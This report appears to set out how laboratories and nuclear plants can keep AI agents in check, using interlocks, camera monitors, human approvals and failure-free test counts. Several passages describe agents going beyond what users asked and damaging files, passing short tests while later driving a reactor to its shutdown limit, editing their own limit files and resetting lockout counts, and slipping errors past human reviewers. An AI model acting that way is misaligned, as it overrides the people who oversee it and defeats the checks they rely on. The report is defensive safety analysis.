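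*LabGuard* (2026) tests software that turns a laboratory's written rules into automatic checks. Of the 70 unsafe cases in the test set, 16 involved hazards that the software could not represent, so it could detect at most 77% of the cases. Making the existing checks more accurate would not help with those 16, because each would need a new kind of check.

### Chemist Eye as an independent monitor

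A monitor can watch the room as well as the commands. Chemist Eye, which Munguia-Galeano and colleagues developed at the University of Liverpool, has its own cameras and computers. Thermal cameras look for hot spots, and an AI model that answers questions about images looks for people who may have collapsed or are not wearing lab coats. The system can stop or move the laboratory's mobile robots, play spoken warnings and send messages to staff.

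The researchers report 88% accuracy in spotting hazards and 95% in deciding where to move the robots. They used recorded images and simulated emergencies because staging real emergencies would have been dangerous. The table gives the errors on a harder set of images, some showing several people or people partly hidden from view. LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3 are small models that can run without an internet connection, and YOLOv8-pose is a conventional program that identifies body positions.

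| | Missing lab coats missed | False alarms about lab coats | People on the floor missed | False alarms about people on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 14% | 9% | 2% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 23% | 11% | 3% | 17% |
| YOLOv8-pose | Not tested | Not tested | 37% | 2% |

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish missed collapses from false alarms. Missing 2% of collapsed people might be acceptable in an extra safeguard, but false alarms could make it unusable. If a camera checked a working chemist once a minute with LLaVA-7B's false-alarm rate, it would raise about 15 false alarms an hour.

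The 95% figure also depends on a fixed rule. In simulated fires, LLaVA-7B chose suitable positions for the robots in 18 of 20 trials when ordinary software had first removed the unsafe positions from its list. Without this filter, when the list included all valid positions, it succeeded in only 3 of 20, and in some trials it sent robots close to the fire.

Chemist Eye is also limited by its speed. Thermal readings arrive in about 0.3 seconds, but the two LLaVA models took 6 to 18 seconds per image in the harder test, and a solvent fire can spread within seconds. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues say that the system is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system and that fire alarms and emergency shut-offs should remain the main protection. Even if Chemist Eye missed only 2% of dangers, its probability of failure on demand would be 20 times that of an interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands.

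### How often the interlock has to act

When demands are rare, the frequency of accidents follows from a simple multiplication:

accident frequency = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a chemist runs the flow-chemistry rig and the temperature reaches the interlock's limit once every two years. If the interlock fails on one demand in 1,000, accidents happen 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. An agent then takes over and runs the rig so close to the limit that the interlock has to act every month. With the same interlock, accidents now happen 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 times a year, or about once in 83 years, which is 24 times as often.

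To return to the original frequency by improving only the interlock, the laboratory would need one that failed only once in 24,000 demands. Britain's nuclear regulator does not normally accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system, so reducing the number of demands would usually be easier.

#### Why the interlock's rating may no longer apply

Frequent demands also undermine the figure of 0.001. An interlock can fail without anyone noticing, for example if its relay contacts weld together. Suppose this happens once in 500 years on average, and staff test the interlock once a year. The failure stays hidden for six months on average, so the interlock is out of action for 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 of the time, which is its probability of failure on demand.

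The fraction is useful only if demands are rare compared with tests. Safety standards for such equipment generally use it where demands come no more than once a year, and use the rate of dangerous failures where demands are more frequent.

With monthly demands, a hidden failure would probably be followed by a demand within weeks, long before the annual test. Almost every hidden failure would therefore cause an accident, giving about one accident in 500 years. The simple multiplication gives one in 83 years, which is too pessimistic here. If the interlock instead has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each demand, perhaps because a valve sometimes sticks, the 24-fold increase is correct.

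The actual result could also be worse than the multiplied figure, because frequent use may wear out a relay or valve, and an agent may create demands that the designers did not expect. For example, an interlock that takes ten seconds to respond may be fast enough for a stuck thermostat but too slow for a runaway reaction in a new mixture.

#### Limiting the number of demands

A short test may not reveal how many demands an agent will cause. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) tests controller settings on a simulated reactor whose reaction gives off heat. One setting passed a standard check of how quickly the controller responded. In a full simulated batch, however, the same setting made the temperature swing more and more widely until it reached the 100 °C shutdown limit after about an hour and a half. An agent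 that adjusted a controller could also choose a setting that passes a short test but later drives the reactor to its shutdown limit.

The laboratory can limit demands on the interlock by locking the agent out after a set number of shutdowns. If it allows three a year and the interlock fails on one demand in 1,000, the expected accident frequency cannot exceed 0.003 a year, or about once in 333 years. The safety case would then need evidence that the lockout works, but it would not need to predict the agent's behaviour. The agent must also be unable to reset the count. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory system that stores its count of failures permanently, so restarting the server does not clear it.

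### Where the separation breaks down

#### Hazards that nothing measures

A temperature interlock cannot stop a poisonous gas from forming at a permitted temperature. If the agent chooses the wrong reagent, every reading on the rig may look normal while gas leaks from a joint. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitor for liquid-handling robots, says that failures in open-source self-driving laboratories often go unnoticed until a later test fails or someone sees an empty well. An empty well is harmless, but the missing liquid may have spilled.

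If a suitable detector exists for that gas, the laboratory could add one that shuts down the rig. Otherwise it could keep the dangerous reagent out of the agent's reach, or supply too little to seriously harm anyone even if all of it were released. These measures work without detecting the agent's mistake.

#### One sensor for both jobs

*Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* notes that IEC 61511, an international standard for safety equipment in the process industries, requires the protection function to be independent of the control function. If the two share a temperature sensor, a reading that is too low causes the controller to overheat the liquid and also keeps the interlock from tripping.

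Suppose one demand in ten begins with such a sensor fault. The interlock fails on all of those demands and on one in 1,000 of the rest, so its overall probability of failure is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.001), or about 0.1. Sharing the sensor has made the interlock roughly 100 times as likely to fail.

A simulator or barrier function that uses the same sensor has the same weakness. The interlock needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type and placed where the liquid is likely to be hottest.

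#### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Range checks usually examine one command at a time, so they can miss a dangerous sequence of commands that are each within limits. For example, an agent controlling a stirred vessel could add permitted amounts of reagent while the vessel is cold, so that the reaction barely starts and the reagent builds up. If the agent then warmed the vessel to a permitted temperature, the accumulated reagent would react all at once, releasing heat faster than the cooling system could remove it.

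Du and colleagues recommend blocking dangerous combinations of instrument states as well as dangerous single commands. They also prefer tools that run a complete, tested procedure, so the agent supplies only a few values and ordinary code sets the order of the steps. This helps within one procedure, but the agent may still choose which procedure to run next.

Limiting the amount of reagent available can cap the vessel's temperature regardless of the order in which the agent adds it. If reacting all the available reagent would warm the vessel by at most 40 °C, and the heater cannot take it above 100 °C, no order of additions can push it past 140 °C. Chemists would still have to check that no second reaction, such as the product breaking down and releasing more heat, begins below that temperature.

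#### An agent that can change its limits

A range check stored in a file that the agent can edit is not really outside the agent. Du and colleagues recommend running agent-written code under a low-privilege account that can reach only the files and connections the code needs. Passwords should stay with the service that uses them. The system in *La Agente Óptima* does not run chemistry until a technician has completed the setup, which can be done only at the robot's own computer, not over the remote connection the agent uses.

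PUDA forbids changing a driver during an experiment, but an agent that helps write the driver's next version could still weaken a limit by mistake. The reviewer might overlook one altered number among hundreds of lines of code. The laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping the limits in a separate file that only a named engineer can change, and by retesting every limit after each update.

The final interlock should not depend on any of this software. Purdue used a one-way data link to protect the main controls of its PUR-1 reactor from outside commands. A laboratory rig can use a simpler arrangement, an interlock circuit with no network connection and a temperature limit set by a dial in a locked cabinet. If the agent also controls a robot arm, the cabinet and its key should be out of the arm's reach.

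## Can a human supervisor serve as a safeguard?

A human supervisor can protect against a hazard that the person can see and that develops slowly enough to correct. Supervision is a much weaker check on a long stream of routine commands, and almost useless against a hazard that develops in seconds. In three experiments with software agents, people missed between 40% and 86% of the harmful or faulty actions researchers had planted.

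Designers often expect a human supervisor to guard against hazards that interlocks and command limits don't cover. The supervisor may have any of three jobs, shown here for the flow-chemistry rig.

| Job | Must see | Must understand | Must do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | The command and the rig's present state | What the command will do after all the earlier ones | Approve or refuse | As long as the process can safely wait |
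| Watch and step in | Live readings and the agent's actions | What should be happening at this point | Stop the agent and make the rig safe | From the first sign of trouble until harm occurs |
| Answer a call when the system gives up | The alarm and a record of what the agent did | How the rig got into this state and which controls still work | Run the rig by hand | The same, minus the time to arrive or log in |

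### Approving each command

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

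Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, so a chemist standing beside a hot reactor has more reason than they did to read each request.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a better but still poor result. In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action let through 40% of those seven. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation after so few decisions. An automated reviewer let through about 46%, so software does not always do better than people. Participants who wrote standing rules did worst, at 60%, mainly because they told the system to ask them before acting and then approved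 the requests.

Some approval requests don't give a supervisor enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect. A request to "set pump 2 to zero" has the same flaw if it doesn't mention the reactive liquid in the heated tube.

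#### From a short trial to a working day

Suppose a laboratory tests a supervisor with 20 requests, ten of them dangerous, and she refuses nine of the dangerous ones. In normal work the agent sends her 300 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one arrives about every three days. If she still refused 90% of these, she would approve a dangerous request about once a month.

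The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%. If hers fell in the same proportion, she would catch about 26% of dangerous requests and approve one every four or five days. She would also struggle to find the time to do better, because 300 checks at two minutes each take ten hours.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and concludes that beyond some point, sending a reviewer more requests makes the system less safe. This result has not been drawn from a study of people. Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

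A laboratory would therefore do better to ask for fewer approvals and reserve them for important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone. On the rig, the agent could change the flow rate within tested limits by itself but would need approval to add a new reagent, because a reagent can't be removed once it's added.

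### Watching and stepping in

Automation that rarely fails gives its supervisor little practice in noticing failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the 18 studies used professional operators in realistic settings.

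Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied eight crews of expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system at different levels of automation, and more automation did not make them worse at handling a failure. Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a valve, while the procedure system kept working. The study therefore tested whether automation helps operators deal with a plant fault, but did not test whether they notice when the automation itself is wrong. Noticing such errors matters more when supervising an AI agent, so the study offers little reassurance about human supervision of one.

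Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people detect fewer failures when a system is more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they detect fewer than when they do the task by hand. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that advises doctors on prescriptions, says that warnings, training and deliberate exposure to failures have had little success in reducing automation bias. Some people open the information that would reveal a mistake and still do not notice it.

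Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a hidden defect, and participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional alarm will not keep a supervisor alert all day.

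Showing the operator more of what the automation is doing may not be enough. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped operators perform better when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it carried out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does.

The best evidence from a real instrument comes from an X-ray beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one scientist who supervised a team of agents there for more than 50 hours over three sessions. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' recorded errors in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. These percentages exclude any errors that nobody noticed.

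The scientist caught mistakes that the agents had missed. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a map that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. The agents mostly looked for errors in code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. A chemist on the rig could help in the same way, for example by noticing that a clear liquid has turned brown.

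### Taking over when the system gives up

A supervisor who answers a call has not been following the process, so they must work out what the agent did and what state the equipment is in before they can act. The graduate students who log in to the A-Lab from bed can usually take their time because the robots have stopped, but on the flow-chemistry rig, the liquid keeps reacting while the chemist reads the log.

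The chemist also needs to know how to run the rig by hand. The first people to supervise an automated process have often operated it manually, but their successors may never have. *Looks Fine to Me* quotes an interview with an AI user whose coding skills were "getting rusty", though one remark is little evidence of how fast operators lose their skills.

Practice with failures may help. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes tests on air separation, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. A software controller was set to make wrong decisions during three changes in output, and two novice operators had to take control from it. The one who had trained with the software took over sooner and scored higher. Two people are far too few to prove that the training works, but a laboratory could easily run similar drills on a simulator or with harmless liquids.

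### How nuclear practice credits an operator

A nuclear safety analysis can rely on an operator's action only if there is evidence that the person will have enough time, clear indications, a written procedure and suitable training. Analysts then use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance that the operator will fail. One NRC method, IDHEAS, covers failures to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the action. It also adjusts the estimate for conditions such as workload and the complexity of the situation.

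Time can be treated separately. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, follow NRC guidance that describes the time an operator needs with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which long delays are more common than on a symmetrical one. For actions inside a control room, the recommended spread is 0.28. The chance that the operator runs out of time is then:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(time available ÷ median time needed) ÷ 0.28)

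Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, and ln is the natural logarithm. For an action with a median time of ten minutes, the formula gives these results:

| Time available | Chance that the operator is too late |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 7% |
| 20 minutes | 0.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.004% |

Giving the operator more time helps a great deal at first, but the operator may still misread a display or choose the wrong action. If the chance of such a mistake is 1%, increasing the time from 20 to 30 minutes only reduces the total chance of failure from about 1.7% to 1%. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) recorded 22 errors in 518 simulated tasks (4.25%). Some participants confused displays with nearly identical labels, such as "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001".

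Suppose the pumps on the flow-chemistry rig stop at 140 °C and the liquid warms by 10 °C a minute, reaching 170 °C in three minutes. A chemist in the room who typically needs one minute to respond will almost always be in time, but a chemist at home who typically needs ten minutes will almost always be too late. The chemist at home therefore can't count as a safeguard against this hazard in the safety case.

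These methods estimate how well people operate a plant, which is a different task from supervising an agent. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, note that researchers have not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operations affect trust in language models. An applicant would have to measure how well its own supervisors catch the agent's mistakes.

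### NuHF-Claw

NuHF-Claw, which Xiao and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University in Beijing, limits an agent's role in a nuclear control room according to an estimate of the operator's mental state. It works in stages:

1. A neural network identifies what has gone wrong from the plant's readings.
2. Software matches the emergency procedure to the buttons and screens the operator must use.
3. A computer model of human thinking predicts how long the operator will take, how heavy the workload will be and where confusion is likely.
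4. A language model estimates the chance that the operator will make a mistake.
5. A "safety gate" combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the agent may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the agent may only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve each one.

The gate keeps the operator in charge, but it requires a human decision just when the software estimates that the operator is overloaded. This may stop a bad command from the agent, or it may add another task for an operator who is already struggling.

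Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. They describe the participants as three graduate students in one part of the paper and as six people in another. Each person spent 20 to 40 minutes on reactor shutdown procedures. The predicted times closely matched records of the participants' cursor movements, and the predicted workload agreed with their questionnaire answers.

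This is some evidence that the model can predict how students use the simulator. The researchers did not compare operators with and without the gate, so the test doesn't show that the gate prevents mistakes. The language model's estimate could also be too slow, since it can take up to 150 seconds of the three minutes available in the rig example.

### What Part 53 allows

Part 53, the NRC's optional licensing route for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. It relaxes the rules on operators most for plants classed as "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants must meet their safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident.

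Operators at these plants do not need individual NRC licences, unlike operators at plants that depend on human action. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* sets out a general licence for anyone employed in a job that may involve the controls, provided they follow its restrictions. The company must still train and examine them. The licence covers an "individual employed" at the plant, so an AI agent presumably could not hold one, and the company would need a person to take responsibility for the agent's use of the controls.

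K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes two other changes. Applicants can use analysis to justify the number of licensed operators, without seeking an exemption. With appropriate safeguards, a plant may also adjust its output automatically in response to outside signals, which the older rules do not allow. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* says that Part 53 contemplates remote operation. An applicant would still have to justify remote operation for a particular plant, which would be much easier if nobody had to act quickly in an accident.

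### When a person makes things worse

Some evidence favours leaving people out. *Impact of Automation*, Balfe's study of railway signalling, found that the highest level of automation gave the lowest workload and the most consistent performance, even during disruption. At Brookhaven, the scientist gave the agents a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught both mistakes. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous if a reaction continues in the meantime.

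The argument against relying on a human supervisor is convincing for fast hazards that a sensor can measure, such as overpressure, overheating or a sudden rise in reactor power. An automatic system should respond to these hazards without waiting for approval, and the supervisor should not be able to block it. The argument is also convincing where the supervisor would have to approach a source of radiation or poisonous gas.

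A human supervisor is more useful against slow hazards and those that no sensor measures. Before a run, a chemist can notice that two reagents should never be mixed or that a bottle has the wrong label. During a run, the supervisor may have time to investigate a slow leak or an unexpected colour. After an automatic shutdown, someone has to decide whether the equipment is safe to restart.

Even an imperfect supervisor can reduce the number of times the interlock has to act. If a supervisor prevented half of the agent's monthly demands on the interlock in the earlier example, accidents would happen about once every 167 years instead of once every 83. The laboratory would need evidence from ordinary shifts, not a short trial, that the supervisor prevents that many. It could occasionally insert fake dangerous requests that the equipment will not carry out, and record how often the supervisor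 refuses them.

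## How much testing would show that an agent is safe enough?

If an agent completes about 4,600 test runs without a failure, a laboratory can be 99% confident that it fails in no more than one run in 1,000. At one run an hour, around the clock, this would take about six months. Showing with the same confidence that the agent fails in no more than one run in 10,000 takes ten times as many runs. However, these results hold only if the runs are independent, resemble real work, are judged reliably and test the same agent that the laboratory goes on to use. All of these conditions are harder to meet with AI agents.

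### Counting runs without a failure

A run on the flow-chemistry rig counts as a failure if the agent lets the liquid reach the interlock's limit of 170 °C. If each run has an independent probability p of failure, the agent has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n runs without one. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would pass a test of 100 runs about 90% of the time, so such a short test is almost useless for showing that an agent is safe enough.

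The test has to be long enough that an unacceptable agent would probably fail it. If the laboratory wants confidence C, an agent with failure probability p should pass with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of runs, which the laboratory rounds up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, n is roughly 3/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

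| Failure probability to rule out | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence | Time for 99%, at one run an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 19 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5 years |

The 99% means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test only 1% of the time. A laboratory therefore can't keep retesting until the agent passes. If it reworded the agent's prompt after each failed test and the rewording made no real difference, an agent at the limit would have an 18% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests. If the laboratory wants to allow one failed run in a test, it has to decide that before testing and plan about 6,600 runs instead of 4,603.

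The interlock determines how strict the test must be. If the laboratory plans 5,000 runs a year and wants no more than one demand a year on its interlock, the agent can fail in at most one run in 5,000. Showing this takes about 23,000 runs, or more than four and a half years of normal work.

Testing the agent on staged problems would be much quicker. Suppose a problem, such as a blockage or a bad reading, occurs in one run in 100, and the agent can cause a demand only in those runs. It can then mishandle one problem in 50 and still meet the target. Ruling out a higher rate takes 228 staged problems. But the laboratory must know how often problems really arise, and the method fails if the agent can create a new kind of problem in an otherwise normal run.

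### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined the limits of testing. Its best-known example is aircraft software, for which the target was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, testers would need 114 years to accumulate those hours, and 4.6 times as long to be 99% confident that the software met the target.

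Littlewood and Strigini argued that a period without failures is good evidence only about a future period of similar length. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the probability of getting through m more is:

P = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 4,603 perfect runs, the chance of a failure somewhere in the next 4,604 is therefore one half.

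They also considered evidence from good development practice, experience with similar software, the use of several different versions, and mathematical proof. Each could add some confidence, but they concluded that none could make up for the enormous shortfall in testing.

A designer can avoid needing such a strong claim by adding a separate safeguard, as at Sizewell B. If an agent overheats the rig in one run in 1,000 and an independent interlock fails on one demand in 1,000, the liquid overheats unchecked in one run in a million, a rate that no practical test of the agent alone could support.

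### Using what is already known

Testers usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it. Bayesian inference lets them combine that belief, expressed as a probability distribution called a prior, with the test results. But few people could honestly specify a full distribution for an unfamiliar system, and an optimistic prior could make a poor system look good.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below a particular figure, according to ONR's 2021 advisory report on AI. Many probability distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. Which distribution that is depends on the question, so an assessor who wants to predict next year's failures may need a different one.

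Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the agent's failure probability is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than p, a less demanding figure. In the worst case, an acceptable agent fails at exactly the rate ε, and an unacceptable one fails only just more often than p, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that the agent meets the target is:

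C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table uses a target of one failure in 1,000 runs and a final confidence of 99%.

| Starting confidence that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 95% | 1,834 |

With a starting confidence of 90%, the laboratory needs 42% fewer runs than the 4,603 from the simpler formula. With a starting confidence of 50%, it needs more than 4,603, because the method uses worst-case assumptions for everything the assessor has not stated. "Confidence" in this method means the probability that the agent being tested meets the target, whereas in the simpler formula it describes how reliably the test rejects a bad agent.

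The starting figure is hard to justify. ONR's principles allow a licensee without reliability data to use precedents from comparable circumstances, and the maker of a conventional pump controller may have years of records from similar products. An AI agent has few comparable predecessors, and laboratories publish little about their failures. If a laboratory claims a starting confidence of 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, then after 2,663 perfect runs the chance that the agent misses the target is about 8%, rather than the 1% stated in the safety case.

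### A simulated reactor with no large errors

A study from December 2025 shows that training can greatly reduce failures, but that even a perfect test result may prove little. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* describes a language model with 360 million parameters, far smaller than the models behind most agents. The model receives a reactor's current power and a target power, then outputs six numbers that set the position, start time and speed of two groups of control rods. A simulator of a pressurised-water reactor carries out the command and calculates the final power.

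The researchers trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated scenarios. They then tested each version in 2,000 new runs.

| Training scenarios | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% | Errors above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% | 0 |

Some of the figures conflict. If 96.0% of runs were within 10%, the second row should show 80 large errors, not 89. The paper also gives the best version's worst error as under 2%, although 53 of that version's runs missed the target by more than 5%. But these discrepancies are much too small to explain the improvement.

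There were no large errors in 2,000 runs, so the formula gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure is no higher than about 1 in 435 per run. The researchers say that an error above 10% would trigger protective action in a real reactor. If an operator changed the power ten times a day, a controller that failed once in every 435 changes would trigger the protection system about eight times a year.

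Most of the large errors came from moving both groups of rods at the same time. In the version trained on 10,000 scenarios, this caused 68 of the 89 large errors. The best version did this in 75 runs and came within 5% of the target in only 23 of them. The other 52 runs account for nearly all its misses. An engineer could block such commands with a simple rule outside the model, then test whether the commands the model gives instead are any better.

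All these tests started with the rods in the same position, and each involved a single change in power. The simulator did not include faulty sensors or sticking rods. The model received no readings while the power was changing, so the tests did not measure whether it could detect and correct a mistake. The researchers say that their results concern reliability in these simulated conditions and do not show that the controller is safe to deploy. An error in the simulator's physics would affect both the training and the tests, so even many more runs might not reveal it.

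### How agents strain the assumptions

#### Independent runs

The reactor researchers cleared the simulator's temporary files after every run so that one run could not affect the next. But a working agent often keeps notes, and if it wrongly records that a solvent is stable at 160 °C, the mistake could spoil every later run with that solvent. Clearing the notes between tests makes the runs more independent but less like real use.

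Repeating the same tests also adds less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. A laboratory with 100 scenarios could reach 4,600 runs by repeating each one 46 times. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for clustered samples gives 4,600 / (1 + 45 × 0.5), or about 196 independent runs. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of about one in 43 runs, whereas 4,600 independent runs would be enough to rule out one in 1,000.

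Some repetition is still necessary, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how language models handle invented words, ran each question three times. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times for only about a third of the questions under the basic prompt. Answers from models run on a company's servers varied somewhat even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

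Newer models are also less consistent than their usual scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three close variations.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

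Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will read a gauge correctly if it has more time to think.

These scores do not measure how often an agent would fail in laboratory work. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Each question also needed only one reply, while an agent makes many decisions in a row. If an agent had a 97% chance of getting each of 50 decisions right, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete only 22% of runs without a mistake. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, but a laboratory that scored each decision separately would not see how often a whole run went wrong.

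#### Tests that resemble real use

The formula applies only if the agent meets the same mix of situations in use as it did in the test. An agent searching for a better yield keeps moving towards conditions that nobody has tried, so its past runs may not be representative of its future ones.

A small change in the mix of runs can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose an agent fails in one run in 10,000 with familiar reagents but in one in 20 with unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar reagents appear in one test in 1,000, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. If they later appear in one run in 20, the rate is about 1 in 385, or 17 times as high, although the agent has not changed. The laboratory could prevent this by allowing only reagents used in the tests, but it would miss some discoveries.

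A reliable system is not necessarily safe. ONR's advisory report points out that a system in a complex environment can meet its specification and still cause an accident. For example, an agent could hold the correct temperature in every test while producing a gas that nobody had thought to measure.

#### A correct judge of success

Someone or something has to decide whether each run was a failure. An independent temperature sensor can do this well if the only question is whether the liquid reached 170 °C, but judging whether a plan was safe is much harder.

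If the judge detects only half of all failures, the laboratory needs about 9,200 apparently perfect runs instead of 4,603. If the judge can never detect a certain kind of failure, no number of runs is enough. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in one good run in 1,000, a perfect agent would fail a test of 4,603 runs 99% of the time, so staff would have to investigate each reported failure.

Many laboratories will be tempted to use a language model as the judge. Such a judge may consistently favour certain models, and asking more questions does not average out this bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines how well such scores hold up across different questions and judges, on a scale where 0.8 is the conventional standard. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, the estimated chance that a single judge could reach 0.8 with any number of questions was 0.0%. On three of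 the study's four question sets, two judges marking 30 questions gave more reliable results than one judge marking any number.

Those tests compared the quality of written answers, so the figures do not apply directly to a chemical rig. But a laboratory that has money for either more tests or a second, different judge may learn more from the second judge.

#### An unchanged system

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and settings that was tested. When a supplier releases a new version of the model, the laboratory's count of failure-free runs starts again from zero. A new prompt can also reset the count. For example, an instruction to finish sooner could lead the agent to run the rig closer to its limit. If the laboratory gives the agent control of another valve, the earlier runs include no sequence of commands that uses it.

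The reactor study shows why an apparent improvement needs new tests. The researchers trained another version of the model to work from two starting rod positions. From the original position, the share of runs within 5% of the target rose from 97.4% to 99.6%. But large errors returned, the worst being 10.5%, and the share within 1% fell from 92.0% to 67.3%. From the second position, the worst error was 21.2%. Someone who looked only at the 5% figure would have missed these large errors.

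Frequent updates can make a strong claim impossible. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the laboratory does 5,000 runs a year, each version completes about 1,250 runs. Even if none fails, the laboratory can rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 270 before it has to start again.

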